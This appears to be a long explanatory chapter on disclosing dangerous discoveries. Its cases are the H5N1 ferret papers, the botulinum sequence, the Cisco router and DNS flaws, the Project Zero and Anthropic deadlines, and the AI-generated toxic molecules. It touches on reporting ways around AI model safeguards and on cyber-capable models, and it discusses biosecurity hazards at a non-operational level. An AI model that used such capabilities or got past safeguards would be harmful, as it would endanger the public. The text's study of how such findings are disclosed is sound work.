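In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread reliably between people. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* records that Fouchier called the experiment "stupid," the result "very bad news" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make."

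Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different type of experiment. Both projects were gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the US government had funded them. Unlike Jackson and Ramshaw, the two virologists had set out to learn whether the virus could change in this way, and they could have decided before they began whom to tell if it did.

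Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reports that the editors asked the advisory board for a security review, and that there was no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project after submission. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the board examined the papers in October, and its decision became public in December. The board wanted the journals to publish the conclusions but omit details of the methods. Only authorised researchers would receive those details, which was an early example of tiered access. The board's chair explained that it did not want to keep the information from anyone with a legitimate need for it.

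By then Fouchier had told a conference that the experiment worked, and newspapers around the world had reported it. In Bostrom's terms, the idea hazard was already public, so the board could restrict only the data hazard. Two laboratories also had the viruses, regardless of what the journals published. The board became involved at the last stage of the project, when only the text was left to review.

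On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced that they would pause this kind of research for 60 days. They defended its value but said governments and the public needed time to discuss it. The pause lasted a year. It was a real concession because it stopped the next experiments, but it did not resolve the dispute over the two finished papers.

The World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva that February, attended by both researchers and many other flu specialists. Most participants favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a workable system for giving the details only to those who needed them, as the board had recommended.

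The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions, and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, attributes the reversal to the revisions. Fouchier had by then explained that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, which was very different from the impression his remarks in Malta had given. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full, complained to NIH that the agenda and choice of speakers had been designed to produce this outcome. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

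The researchers kept a surprising amount of control throughout, although they had less to decide as time went on:

| Stage | What others did | What the researchers could still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the experiments | The US government agreed to fund them | Whether to try, and what result would make them stop and ask |
| September 2011 | Nothing yet | How much to say in Malta, and in what words |
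| December 2011 | The board asked for the methods to come out | Whether to comply, since the request was advice |
| January 2012 | Governments and the press debated the papers | Whether to pause further experiments |
| March 2012 | The board reconsidered | How to revise and explain the papers |
| April 2012 | The Dutch government demanded an export licence | Whether Fouchier would apply, refuse or go to court |

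### Whether the papers were worth the risk

The mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in wild bird flu, though not all in the same strain, so supporters of publication argued that a similar virus might already be evolving naturally. They said publication could help health officials spot a dangerous strain earlier by showing them which mutations to look for. One drug company's representative went further, telling the advisory board in 2014 that stopping research like Fouchier's would leave firms unable to develop antiviral drugs.

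Evans doubts much of this. A pandemic virus might not carry the mutations that appeared in the laboratory, and the same mutation can have different, even opposite, effects in different strains. He also points out that a research paper protects nobody unless someone collects samples in the countries where new strains are likely to appear, manufacturers make enough vaccine, and health workers deliver it. All of these steps were weak. If they fail, the public does not get the promised benefit, but someone who wants to misuse the paper may need only the paper and a competent laboratory.

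He does give one reason against censoring such papers afterwards. The World Health Organization's plan for pandemic influenza depends on countries sharing information, and a country that hands over its virus samples may reasonably resent being refused the results. He also warns against leaving the decision to scientists alone, because people tend to give extra weight to benefits close to them, such as their own enjoyment of research.

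Evans's criticisms seem strong against the claims about drugs and vaccines. They are weaker against the more modest claim that virologists learned from the papers that bird flu could adapt to spread between mammals. But Fouchier had already reported that in Malta without publishing any methods. Publishing the full papers therefore had to be justified by what specialists could do with the details, which was the least certain part of the argument.

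### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government separately treated Fouchier's revised manuscript as technology covered by European rules on the export of dual-use goods, and said he needed a licence to send it to *Science* in the United States. Fouchier thought the demand was wrong but applied, and he received the licence in late April 2012. His employer then went to court to argue that he had never needed it.

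In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The European rules exempt basic scientific research, but the court decided that the exemption did not cover Fouchier's work because the work had a practical aim. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 without deciding the main question, because Fouchier had already received his licence and had nothing more to gain from the case.

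This left European researchers unsure whether they need a licence to share their work. If the district court was right, they may need one even for a manuscript they intend to publish, and perhaps for data sent to a colleague outside the European Union for a second opinion. Before asking someone abroad to check a dangerous result, a researcher should ask the employer's export-control office. She can usually describe the problem to the colleague in general terms while she waits for an answer.

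### The botulinum sequence

Stephen Arnon's group in California, who raised the mistaken alarm over botulinum toxin in 2013, chose secrecy without any board asking for it. They believed they had found an eighth type of the toxin, beyond the seven that doctors knew how to treat, and the journal let them leave the gene sequence out of two papers because there was no antitoxin yet.

Secrecy kept most laboratories from working on an antitoxin and from discovering that the toxin was less of a problem than Arnon's group believed. In 2015 other laboratories reported that it was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. For nearly two years, officials responsible for antitoxin supplies had reason to fear that they could not treat the toxin, although they probably had an effective antitoxin in storage.

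Arnon's group deserve some credit for raising the problem before publication, which avoided the sort of public quarrel that surrounded the bird flu papers. Lewis and colleagues think late attempts at secrecy can be worse than none, because the resulting dispute draws attention to the information, shows attackers which methods experts fear most, and rewards scientists who want notoriety. If the toxin had been untreatable, a short delay would have been sensible.

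But the likely harm was smaller than in the mousepox or bird flu cases. Past weapons programmes had found botulinum toxin hard to spread widely, and Lewis and colleagues describe the worst case as a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe. They think the balance may have favoured at least limited disclosure. Paul Keim, who had chaired the US advisory board when it asked for cuts to the bird flu papers, wrote a commentary on the later tests. He accepted that scientists should identify and reduce dual-use risks, but wrote that it was "an ethical imperative to enable others to counter potential harm with good."

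Arnon's group could have kept the sequence out of the journal and still sent it, with the organism, to two or three public health laboratories before publishing anything, and those laboratories would have learned whether the antitoxins worked. An independent test is particularly urgent when researchers justify secrecy by claiming that no defence exists, because the secrecy may otherwise prevent anyone from finding out that the claim is wrong.

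### US rules since 2012

Fouchier and Kawaoka faced their first security review after they had finished their papers, and the US government has since introduced rules mostly meant to move that review earlier. It issued the first on 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the two papers. Under that policy, federal agencies had to look for dangerous research among the projects they already funded. A companion policy extended similar duties to universities from 2015.

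These policies covered seven types of experiment on a list of 15 organisms and toxins. The list included smallpox but not mousepox, so the rules would not have covered Jackson and Ramshaw's project, even though their discovery had helped to inspire them. Lewis and colleagues argue that clear lines are useful but that it is easy to imagine hazardous work that falls outside them. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, likewise conclude that this label had failed to clearly identify which research needs extra scrutiny. They also observe that the debate had shifted over the decade from deliberate misuse to accidents.

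The next rule came in response to accidents in 2014, when US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. On 17 October that year, the government stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily. The pause affected research well beyond the experiments that had caused the original controversy. *Development of high-yield influenza A virus vaccine viruses* (Ping, 2015), a paper on better vaccine strains, states that the researchers had completed every experiment before the announcement.

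The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. Before NIH funded any proposal that could reasonably be expected to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen, a health department panel had to examine it. In early 2019 *Science* reported that the panel had approved two projects, one led by Kawaoka and the other by Fouchier.

Kawaoka's new grant also included rules for experiments that went further than planned. According to *Science*, he had to notify NIH's infectious disease institute immediately if he found an H5N1 strain that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets, or if he produced an enhanced virus that resisted antiviral drugs. The grant specified whom to notify at the institute and at his university. Ramsay had asked for such a mechanism in 2002. It is useful because nobody has to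 judge mid-experiment whether a result is alarming enough to report.

Such a condition works only if the researcher reports promptly. NIH had given EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation funding research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, a similar instruction in 2016. If a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent, the researchers had to stop experimenting with it and tell NIH. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report one such result right away. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in a 2018 progress report. (NIH also said the viruses were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.) In January 2025 the US health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years, citing this among other failures. A researcher who gets a result covered by such a condition should therefore report it in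 writing the same day, separately from the annual report.

### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024 the White House science office published a single policy to replace the separate rules on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens. It was to take effect a year later and covered far more organisms than the old list of 15. The investigator had to assess the project at the proposal stage and keep assessing it as results came in. If the project appeared to fall within the policy, she had to refer it to her institution's review committee, which would confirm or reject her assessment and help write a plan to reduce the risk. The funding agency then had to approve the plan, and the most dangerous projects needed a further review at department level.

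When the advisory board proposed broader oversight in 2023, virologists complained that such rules would be very hard to carry out. Many also thought the demand for restrictions was driven by unsupported speculation that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Their objection to broad rules has some weight, because a rule broad enough to cover the mousepox work would also cover much harmless research. In Undark's *Should We Make Viruses More Dangerous* (2025), Casadevall, a former member of the board, gave an example of what researchers might lose. If a plant virus had begun to infect insects, scientists might want to know whether it could adapt to other animals and perhaps to people, but testing this would itself be a worrying gain-of-function experiment. He stressed that he was not recommending it.

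On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended funding for such research in the United States, at least until a new policy was complete. The order gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the office missed that deadline in September 2025.

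The order defines dangerous research by its possible outcomes rather than by a list of organisms. These outcomes include making a vaccine less effective and changing which species a pathogen can infect, if the consequences for society could be significant. This definition would have covered the bird flu experiments and very likely the mousepox result.

NIH responded within days, and in June 2025 told the institutions it funds to search their current projects for work that met the definition and report it by the end of the month. A researcher who violates the order can lose all federal life-sciences funding for up to five years, and the government may also hold the employer responsible.

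A federally funded investigator whose project unexpectedly crosses one of these lines has several duties. She should stop the experiments that produced the result and secure the material without destroying it, since other people will need to check what she found. She has to tell her institution's review committee, and the funder if the terms of her award require it. She should not resume until they have answered, because continuing could count as knowingly doing suspended research. The 2025 order made the 2024 policy provisional, so a university's summary of that policy may be out of date, and anyone in this position in late 2026 should read the current terms of the award and ask the funder's programme officer which rules apply.

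The size of the penalties gives a laboratory a reason to interpret an ambiguous result as harmless. The order penalizes violations, not unexpected results, so an investigator protects herself best by reporting promptly. But a report can still get her project suspended and put her colleagues' salaries at risk. Jackson and Ramshaw lost their project after being open about what they found, and under the present rules a researcher could lose hers much sooner, before she has had time to confirm the result.

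Researchers with private funding have fewer obligations. The order set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on research without federal funding, and according to the order, new legislation might be necessary. Without such a law, a scientist at a privately funded company who accidentally makes a more dangerous virus may not have to report it to anyone outside the company, unless the organism is on a controlled list or a local safety rule applies.

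## Computer security: a talk given against an employer's wishes and a coordinated repair

In 2005 Michael Lynn found that attackers could take control of routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. He answered to an employer, the Atlanta security company Internet Security Systems (ISS), but not to a biosafety committee or research funder. That January, Cisco had announced a flaw that could make its routers restart. ISS wanted to protect its customers, but Cisco would not give details, so Lynn's managers told him to work them out from the software.

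In *Router Flaw Is a Ticking Bomb* (Zetter, 2005), Lynn says he studied it overnight and came across a different flaw that could give an attacker full control of a router. Cisco replied that this was impossible. ISS then assigned Lynn to prove Cisco wrong, and on 14 June he convinced a visiting Cisco engineer.

By Lynn's account, Cisco had found the flaw about two weeks before he did, and eWeek's *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn* reports that Cisco's software had included a fix since April. The flaw was therefore not a zero-day vulnerability, meaning one unknown to those who could repair it. But Cisco had not told its customers how serious the flaw was, so they had little reason to install the new software quickly.

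Lynn resigned twice that summer. The first time, his managers at ISS wanted to give a working version of the attack to all their sales engineers and testers. He warned that it would leak, and when one manager replied that this was Cisco's problem, he quit immediately. ISS persuaded him to return by letting him decide who could see the attack. His protest probably worked because he wanted one specific thing that ISS could easily grant.

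The second dispute was about a talk that ISS itself had submitted to Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. About two weeks before the talk, Lynn heard that Cisco might want to join him on stage. ISS then told him he would lose his job unless he cancelled the talk or removed any mention of how he had taken the software apart. According to Zetter, Cisco wanted him to delay the talk for a year, by which time its next operating system would be out.

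An ISS spokeswoman told InternetNews for *No Restraint at Black Hat* that the companies held the talk back because they wanted to do more research first. Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) adds that Cisco objected to Lynn's going outside the industry's usual procedures and showing material that might help an attacker, not to his identifying a flaw. Cisco also said that it and ISS had prepared a safer talk about the same flaw and that the organisers had refused it.

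Lynn thought the new operating system would make the danger worse, because a single attack could then spread from router to router. If he waited a year, his warning would come after the risk had arrived. He also feared that an attack on routers could disable the network customers would need to download a repair. These are good reasons to warn customers soon, but they don't show that the warning had to include a demonstration. Lynn thought a demonstration was necessary because Cisco had already dismissed the claim once.

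### The talk and the lawsuit

Lynn resigned again on 27 July and gave the talk. The next day he admitted that he had misled ISS and the organisers by telling them he would comply, as eWeek reported in *Researcher Defends Decision to Spill Beans on IOS Flaw* (2005). If he had told them the truth, the companies could have gone to court before the talk instead of after it. But the deception gave Cisco a fair complaint against him that had nothing to do with the flaw.

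He told the audience that he understood the companies' duty to their shareholders but felt he had to protect national infrastructure, according to Schneier on Security's *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher* (2005). He left out the attack code. His lawyer, Jennifer Granick, who calls herself "clearly partisan," writes in *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'* (2005) that other researchers thought building an attack from what he showed would take a lot of work.

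Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and Black Hat the same day. They accused Lynn of infringing copyright, misusing trade secrets and breaking his contract. Granick thought the case was weak and doubted that any court would treat a product defect as a protected secret. She settled within 24 hours anyway, because fighting a rich company is expensive and Lynn was willing to do most of what it wanted. He agreed to a permanent injunction, gave up his research material and promised not to distribute the presentation or anything else he had worked on at ISS. He kept the right to discuss internet security using material he had obtained lawfully.

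Hours after the settlement, FBI agents arrived at the conference and asked about his talk. That August, Granick wrote in *More Tales From 'Ciscogate'* (2005) that nobody had charged him and that she was confident nobody would. By November he was working for Juniper, Cisco's main rival, according to eWeek's *Cisco IOS Hacker Finds Work at Juniper* (2005). He recovered quickly, but he had a well-known specialist lawyer within hours and skills that a competitor wanted.

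Cisco published a security notice about the flaw two days after the talk. In November, Cisco (2005) issued a second notice, adding protection against a broader weakness, and attributed the change to research that followed Lynn's demonstration. Cisco knew of no malicious use. Jeff Moss, who ran Black Hat, claims in *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward* (2005) that customers repaired thousands of routers because of the talk. He gives no source for the number, and his conference was a defendant in the lawsuit. Cisco's notices are better evidence that the talk had an effect, since Cisco said it was issuing the first to clear up confusion that Lynn had caused.

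Lynn's choice is easier to defend than most similar choices because a fix already existed and he withheld the part an attacker would most need. An employee who revealed a flaw that nobody could yet repair would need a much stronger reason.

### Kaminsky and the address system

Dan Kaminsky was trying to speed up video streaming in early 2008 when he found a flaw in the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could use the flaw to send people to a false site or intercept their email. Kaminsky wrote a little code to check that he was right, and then had to decide whom to call. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) describes what he did next.

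Kaminsky called Paul Vixie, who ran the nonprofit behind the most commonly used address software. He explained the problem in 20 seconds, and Vixie told him never to repeat it over an unsecured mobile phone. The flaw was in the design of the system rather than in any one product, so no single company could repair it. The two men quietly gathered engineers from the main manufacturers and experts from the US government for a meeting at Microsoft's campus in March. Some attendees flew in without knowing what the flaw was.

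The group chose a stopgap that was fairly easy to install and did not reveal exactly what it repaired. Attackers often study a patch to learn what it fixes, so any vendor that released its patch early would have exposed the others' customers. The vendors therefore agreed to release their patches together on 8 July. More than 80 took part, according to *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* (Claburn, 2008). Kaminsky announced the patch that day, asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days, and promised a full explanation at Black Hat on 6 August.

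Many researchers resented the request. Network administrators had to decide whether to alter a system that their whole organisation relied on, and the patch did not work properly with some corporate firewalls. Without details of the flaw, they could not weigh its danger against the disruption of patching. Some researchers suspected that the announcement was a stunt to publicise the talk. Kaminsky phoned two of the sceptics, Thomas Ptacek and Dino Dai Zovi, and convinced both.

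Halvar Flake, a German researcher, thought silence did more harm than speculation, so he read some basic material, published a guess and invited corrections. A detailed explanation then appeared on a site owned by Ptacek's employer. The company soon took it down, but copies had already spread. Within days, a project that makes attack software for testing had published two working versions of the attack. Shortly afterwards, an attacker took over some of AT&T's servers to show people a fake Google page full of advertisements.

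Kaminsky reported that by early August, after the leak, 70% of Fortune 500 companies had patched their systems and another 15% were working on it. He said internet providers had protected more than 120 million broadband customers, but 30 to 40% of the internet's name servers, the machines that answer address requests, were still vulnerable. The unprotected share was presumably larger on the day of the leak, since companies had been installing the patch throughout the month. Kaminsky told MIT Technology Review (2008) that he was relieved other researchers had not worked out all the implications before his talk.

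The secret lasted from the March meeting until the patch came out, when any leak would have left everyone defenceless, and got out only after thousands of people had the patch to study. In *Black Ops 2008*, his slides for a later conference, Kaminsky (2008) said that the first outsider to find the flaw needed about two days, and that researchers had mostly stayed quiet. The month of silence therefore depended on everyone who had worked out the flaw, and a single company's mistake ended it. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse, although the person who posted the explanation may not have decided to act alone.

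### How coordinated disclosure works

Researchers and companies now usually handle a flaw in five steps:

1. The finder reports it privately to whoever can repair it, with enough detail to reproduce the problem.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and confirms the flaw. If nobody answers, the finder can turn to an outside coordinator.
3. They agree on a date for publication, or the finder sets one.
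4. The vendor writes, tests and releases a patch. If several products share the flaw, their makers release patches together.
5. The finder publishes the details, so that defenders can check the repair and other researchers can learn from it.

Kaminsky's case follows this pattern closely. Lynn's went wrong early because Cisco at first denied that his attack was possible. The companies also never committed to a date, so Cisco could ask for another year shortly before the talk.

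A vendor pays for a repair, but its customers bear most of the risk of waiting. A publication date that the vendor cannot postpone gives the finder leverage by making delay harmful to the vendor too. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted deadlines after Google's researchers had let vendors choose the timing for over a decade. Project Zero (2019) recalls that many repairs in that period took more than six months and some never came. By July 2025 the team had set 90-day deadlines for 2,131 flaws, and only 95 of those flaws had become public before users could get a patch.

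That is a success rate of 95.5%. One vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years, though vendors may have become faster for other reasons too. The deadlines also seem to have led vendors to put Project Zero's reports ahead of other people's, which is further evidence that they had an effect. As a result, a less dangerous flaw with a deadline may get attention before a worse one without a deadline.

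A deadline gives a researcher leverage only if the vendor believes the researcher will publish. Google had extended its deadline in only 10 of about 2,100 cases, and Project Zero's researchers publish with their employer's support. Lynn had neither a fixed date nor a supportive employer. An independent researcher can also set a deadline, but should expect a reluctant vendor to test whether they will keep to it, possibly through a lawyer.

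### Project Zero's rule since November 2026

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had repaired it. The exceptions are flaws that attackers are already using, flaws that others have made public, and cases where the vendor asks for earlier publication. Project Zero may still allow more time on rare occasions, as it did for the hardware flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which took 216 days.

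Under the previous rule, if a vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero gave customers another 30 days to install it before publishing details of the flaw. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the examples of a patch on day 47, with details following on day 77, and a patch on day 83, with details on day 113. Under the new rule, a vendor can no longer delay publication by patching just before the deadline. The details come out on day 90 in both cases, so customers have 43 days to install the first patch and only seven to install the second.

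Silvanovich dropped the extra 30 days because attackers using AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. In 2008 a skilled outsider needed about two days, so the delay was already short, but far more attackers can now do it.

### The case for publishing immediately

Some researchers would publish as soon as they find a flaw. Attackers may already know about it, and users who know can sometimes protect themselves by turning off a feature or switching services. When the address flaw leaked, Kaminsky himself told people to patch at once or switch providers. Publication also gives administrators the facts they need and prevents the vendor from delaying. In 2005, Moss asked how anyone could judge a risk if speakers had to remove the substance from their talks.

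Deadlines reduce delay without exposing every user on the first day. They help less with the complaint about attackers, since keeping a flaw secret doesn't protect users from someone who has already found it. That is why Project Zero and Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, shorten the wait to seven days once they know that attackers are using a flaw. For other flaws, immediate publication makes sense mainly when users can protect themselves without a patch. Most people could not have repaired the address system themselves, and an attack appeared soon after the leak even though a patch existed.

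Project Zero has also argued that publishing a few unrepaired flaws gives attackers little help. Turning one of its reports into a working attack used to take a lot of skill, and anyone with that skill could usually find another flaw instead. This was a reasonable defence of deadlines in 2019, but it is much weaker now that AI can do more of the work, and Silvanovich's own account of faster attacks undercuts it.

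A finder can also announce that a flaw exists without describing it. In July 2025 Project Zero began naming the vendor, the product and the deadline within a week of reporting each flaw. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier said he had mixed feelings about the change. Project Zero answers such doubts by arguing that all complex software has flaws, so an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that a product has another.

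### How AI has strained the deadlines

Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. *Reporting Transparency*, Project Zero's public list of its reports, shows that it sent Apple 14 reports on one day in August 2026, all about image-processing software. Apple had repaired four of the reported flaws by 3 November. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes a plan from October under which a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

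The other problem is that someone else may find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old 90-day wait assumed this was unlikely and that people would be slow to make repairs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 2% chance each month of finding the flaw independently. The flaw would then stay private through a three-month wait 94% of the time. At 30% a month, it would stay private for three months only 34% of the time, and for one month only 70% of the time.

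Both organisations responded within days of each other:

| What changes | Earlier rule | New rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project Zero: publication | After 90 days, or 30 days after a patch released in time | After 90 days in either case; 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic: publication of serious flaws | After 90 days | After 30 days, for reports from 1 January 2027 |
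| Anthropic: publication of other flaws | After 90 days | After 45 days, for reports from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic: full details once a patch exists | 45 days after the patch | 30 days after the patch |
| Anthropic: vendor does not reply | Outside coordinator after 30 days | Outside coordinator after 15 days |

A shorter deadline helps only if vendors respond by repairing flaws sooner, because it does not stop attackers from finding them. Many vendors would have to become much faster. Of the 57 reports from 2026 that Project Zero lists as closed by 3 November, vendors closed 19 within 30 days and 36 within 60. If nothing else had changed, Project Zero would have published two-thirds of the 57 before vendors closed them under a 30-day rule. Vendors had no deadline that short, though, and some could probably have moved faster. FreeType, which makes software for displaying fonts, closed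 each of its four reports within four days.

Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users while vendors were still improving their methods. They also warned that a company facing an impossible deadline might stop trying to meet it. Project Zero therefore chose to shorten the deadline gradually. Anthropic will still negotiate a longer period for systems that are hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and tries to agree with maintainers on a manageable pace before sending them many reports.

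Both organisations have had trouble enforcing deadlines. Six of Project Zero's reports were past their deadline on 3 November without a repair, and five of them concerned Google's own Android or Pixel products. Under its old policy, Anthropic should already have published a number of serious flaws, but it gave the maintainers another 30 days. There may be good reasons for that leniency, but it gives vendors who notice it less reason to believe the next deadline.

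### What carries over to AI capabilities

Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody identifiable can repair the fault, that the repair removes the danger, and that the finder is free to publish. A dangerous capability in an AI model can fail any of these conditions, and which ones it fails depends on the capability and who found it:

| What the researcher finds | Who can repair it | Does the repair remove the danger? | Is the finder free to publish? |
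| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw in one company's software | The vendor | Yes, once users install it | Usually, if independent |
| A way around the safeguards of a company's released model | The developer | For that method, on that model | Often, if independent |
| An ability to break into computers, in an unreleased model | The developer, and the makers of the software at risk | Only in part | Not if she works for the developer |
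| The same ability in a model that anyone can download | Only the makers of the software at risk | Only for the flaws they repair | Usually, if independent |
| An ability to help make a biological weapon, in an unreleased model | The developer, for its own model | Not if other models can do the same | Not if she works for the developer |

The engineer whose test model learned to break into a computer system can report it to her own company, which can restrict the model or delay its release, but she cannot report it to every other developer whose models may soon do the same. A company also cannot recall a model after people have downloaded it. But Kaminsky's case shows that the first condition can be met without a single responsible company. Nobody was in charge of the address system, so he and Vixie had to work out who could repair it and bring those people together.

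For an ability to attack software, those people include the companies whose products are at risk. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie describe Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations restricted access to a model with this ability, as in many respects the responsible disclosure that security researchers had long wanted. The comparison fits the flaws the model has already found, but it fits the ability itself less well, because the model can look for new flaws after the companies have repaired the old ones.

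Repairs can also be incomplete in ordinary software. The 2008 patch did not remove the weakness in the address system, but it raised the number of attempts an attacker needed from tens of thousands to billions, which made it worth doing. Safeguards on an AI model may also be valuable because they make misuse harder, even if they can't prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe warned, however, that a biological capability may have no comparable fix. If a company then follows the software schedule and publishes the details after 90 days, the delay may protect no one and only let attackers know when to expect the details.

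Freedom to publish is the condition an employee is least likely to meet. Project Zero's researchers can promise to publish because Google lets them. An engineer who threatens to release her own company's test results would probably be breaking her contract, and Lynn's experience suggests how quickly a lawsuit can follow. She would also be threatening to create an information hazard, with no assurance that anybody could have a defence ready by her deadline.

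An independent researcher who finds a way around a released model's safeguards is in a much better position. The developer can respond, a change to the model may stop the method from working, and the researcher can often describe the problem publicly without the details needed to repeat it. The five steps work almost unchanged, though the researcher should check whether the method works on other companies' models and, if so, warn those companies before publishing.

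The engineer can still set a deadline, with a consequence other than public disclosure. When a software maintainer does not answer, Anthropic's next step is to contact an outside coordinator, which puts pressure on the maintainer without making the flaw public. She can likewise ask her manager in writing for a decision by a specific date, and name the more senior person she will go to if she has no decision by then.

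## AI-designed poisons and toxins: two discoveries and two ways of telling

In 2021, two scientists at a small drug company found a danger that no particular person or organization could fix. This ruled out coordinated disclosure, and they decided to warn the public. In 2023, two Microsoft researchers found a weakness that a limited number of companies could fix, and they kept it confidential until most of the companies had done so.

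Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for treatments for rare diseases. Its software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and normally avoids those it predicts to be toxic. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that in 2020 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a conference on threats from new technology. The laboratory wanted a talk on how people could misuse drug-design software.

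Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had never considered the question. With time running out, Ekins suggested telling the software to look for toxicity instead of avoiding it. "I hadn't given it a lot of thought," he says in Radiolab's *Bad Ideas* (2023). Urbina made a small change to the program, started it on an ordinary computer and went home.

In under six hours the software produced about 40,000 molecules that met the threshold the two men had set. They recognised some as known chemical weapons that had not been in the training data, including VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents ever made. The software also predicted that many of the unfamiliar molecules would be more toxic than VX. Ekins had expected a few molecules resembling VX. He could not sleep, and kept thinking that they should never have run the program.

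According to Scientific American, the researchers wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and decided not to have the computer narrow down the list, let alone make or test anything. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told the magazine that they were right to stop, because they had already shown that the threat was possible.

### What they kept and what they published

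Ekins and Urbina thought of deleting the list and trying to forget it, but decided against this when they realised that anyone with basic programming skills could produce a similar list from free software and data. Urbina encrypted the file and kept it on a computer with no internet connection. Radiolab describes it as being kept there for an emergency, in case somebody else starts making the molecules.

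In Bostrom's terms, the list was a data hazard, and the news that it took one night to make was an idea hazard. Encrypting the file dealt with the data hazard, but publishing an article would spread the idea. Urbina told The Verge that the two men went back and forth on whether to publish. They had found nobody discussing this kind of misuse and wanted other researchers to know about it, but they did not want to suggest it to someone who would try it. They eventually reasoned that a hostile group might already have thought of it, or soon would.

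They presented the work at the conference without the specifics, and then wrote a short article with Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, who specialise in dual-use questions. Ekins recalls in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that *Science* turned the article down before *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted it. His later slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, add that Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the text before submission. The authors had already removed some details, and the editor and reviewers removed more. The reviewers could examine the parts of the method that readers never saw, so somebody outside the company checked the work.

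Publication took five months, and the journal mistakenly released the article in March 2022 before telling the authors, who found out when blogs picked it up. Ekins thinks it drew far more attention because it appeared soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Australian mousepox researchers had also lost control of their publicity. A researcher with an alarming paper should prepare her answers to reporters when she submits it, because she may get no warning of publication.

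That same month, officials from the White House science office and the National Security Council asked for a briefing. They asked whether the information was locked away, and then asked for the list. Ekins refused. He told Radiolab that chemists who had the list would work out which molecules were easiest to make, and that he did not want to be responsible for the result. The officials accepted his answer. He also refused the scientists who emailed asking for the molecules.

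It is odd that the head of a small company could settle this question alone. Bostrom and colleagues would have urged him to take other people's judgement into account, and he might have offered to let a few government chemists examine the list on the company's computer. His refusal probably made little difference to the government, since its scientists could have produced their own list overnight. For the same reason, it gave little protection against any capable state. But it prevented copies from accumulating in offices and inboxes, where one could have leaked to somebody unable to produce the list without help.

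### Designing a molecule and making one

Several critics thought the article exaggerated the danger. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that such programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought it premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it could readily help produce a weapon. On Radiolab she compared a weapon to an elaborate cake and said that Ekins and Urbina had only a list of ingredients. Scientists had often failed even to make small changes to known agents.

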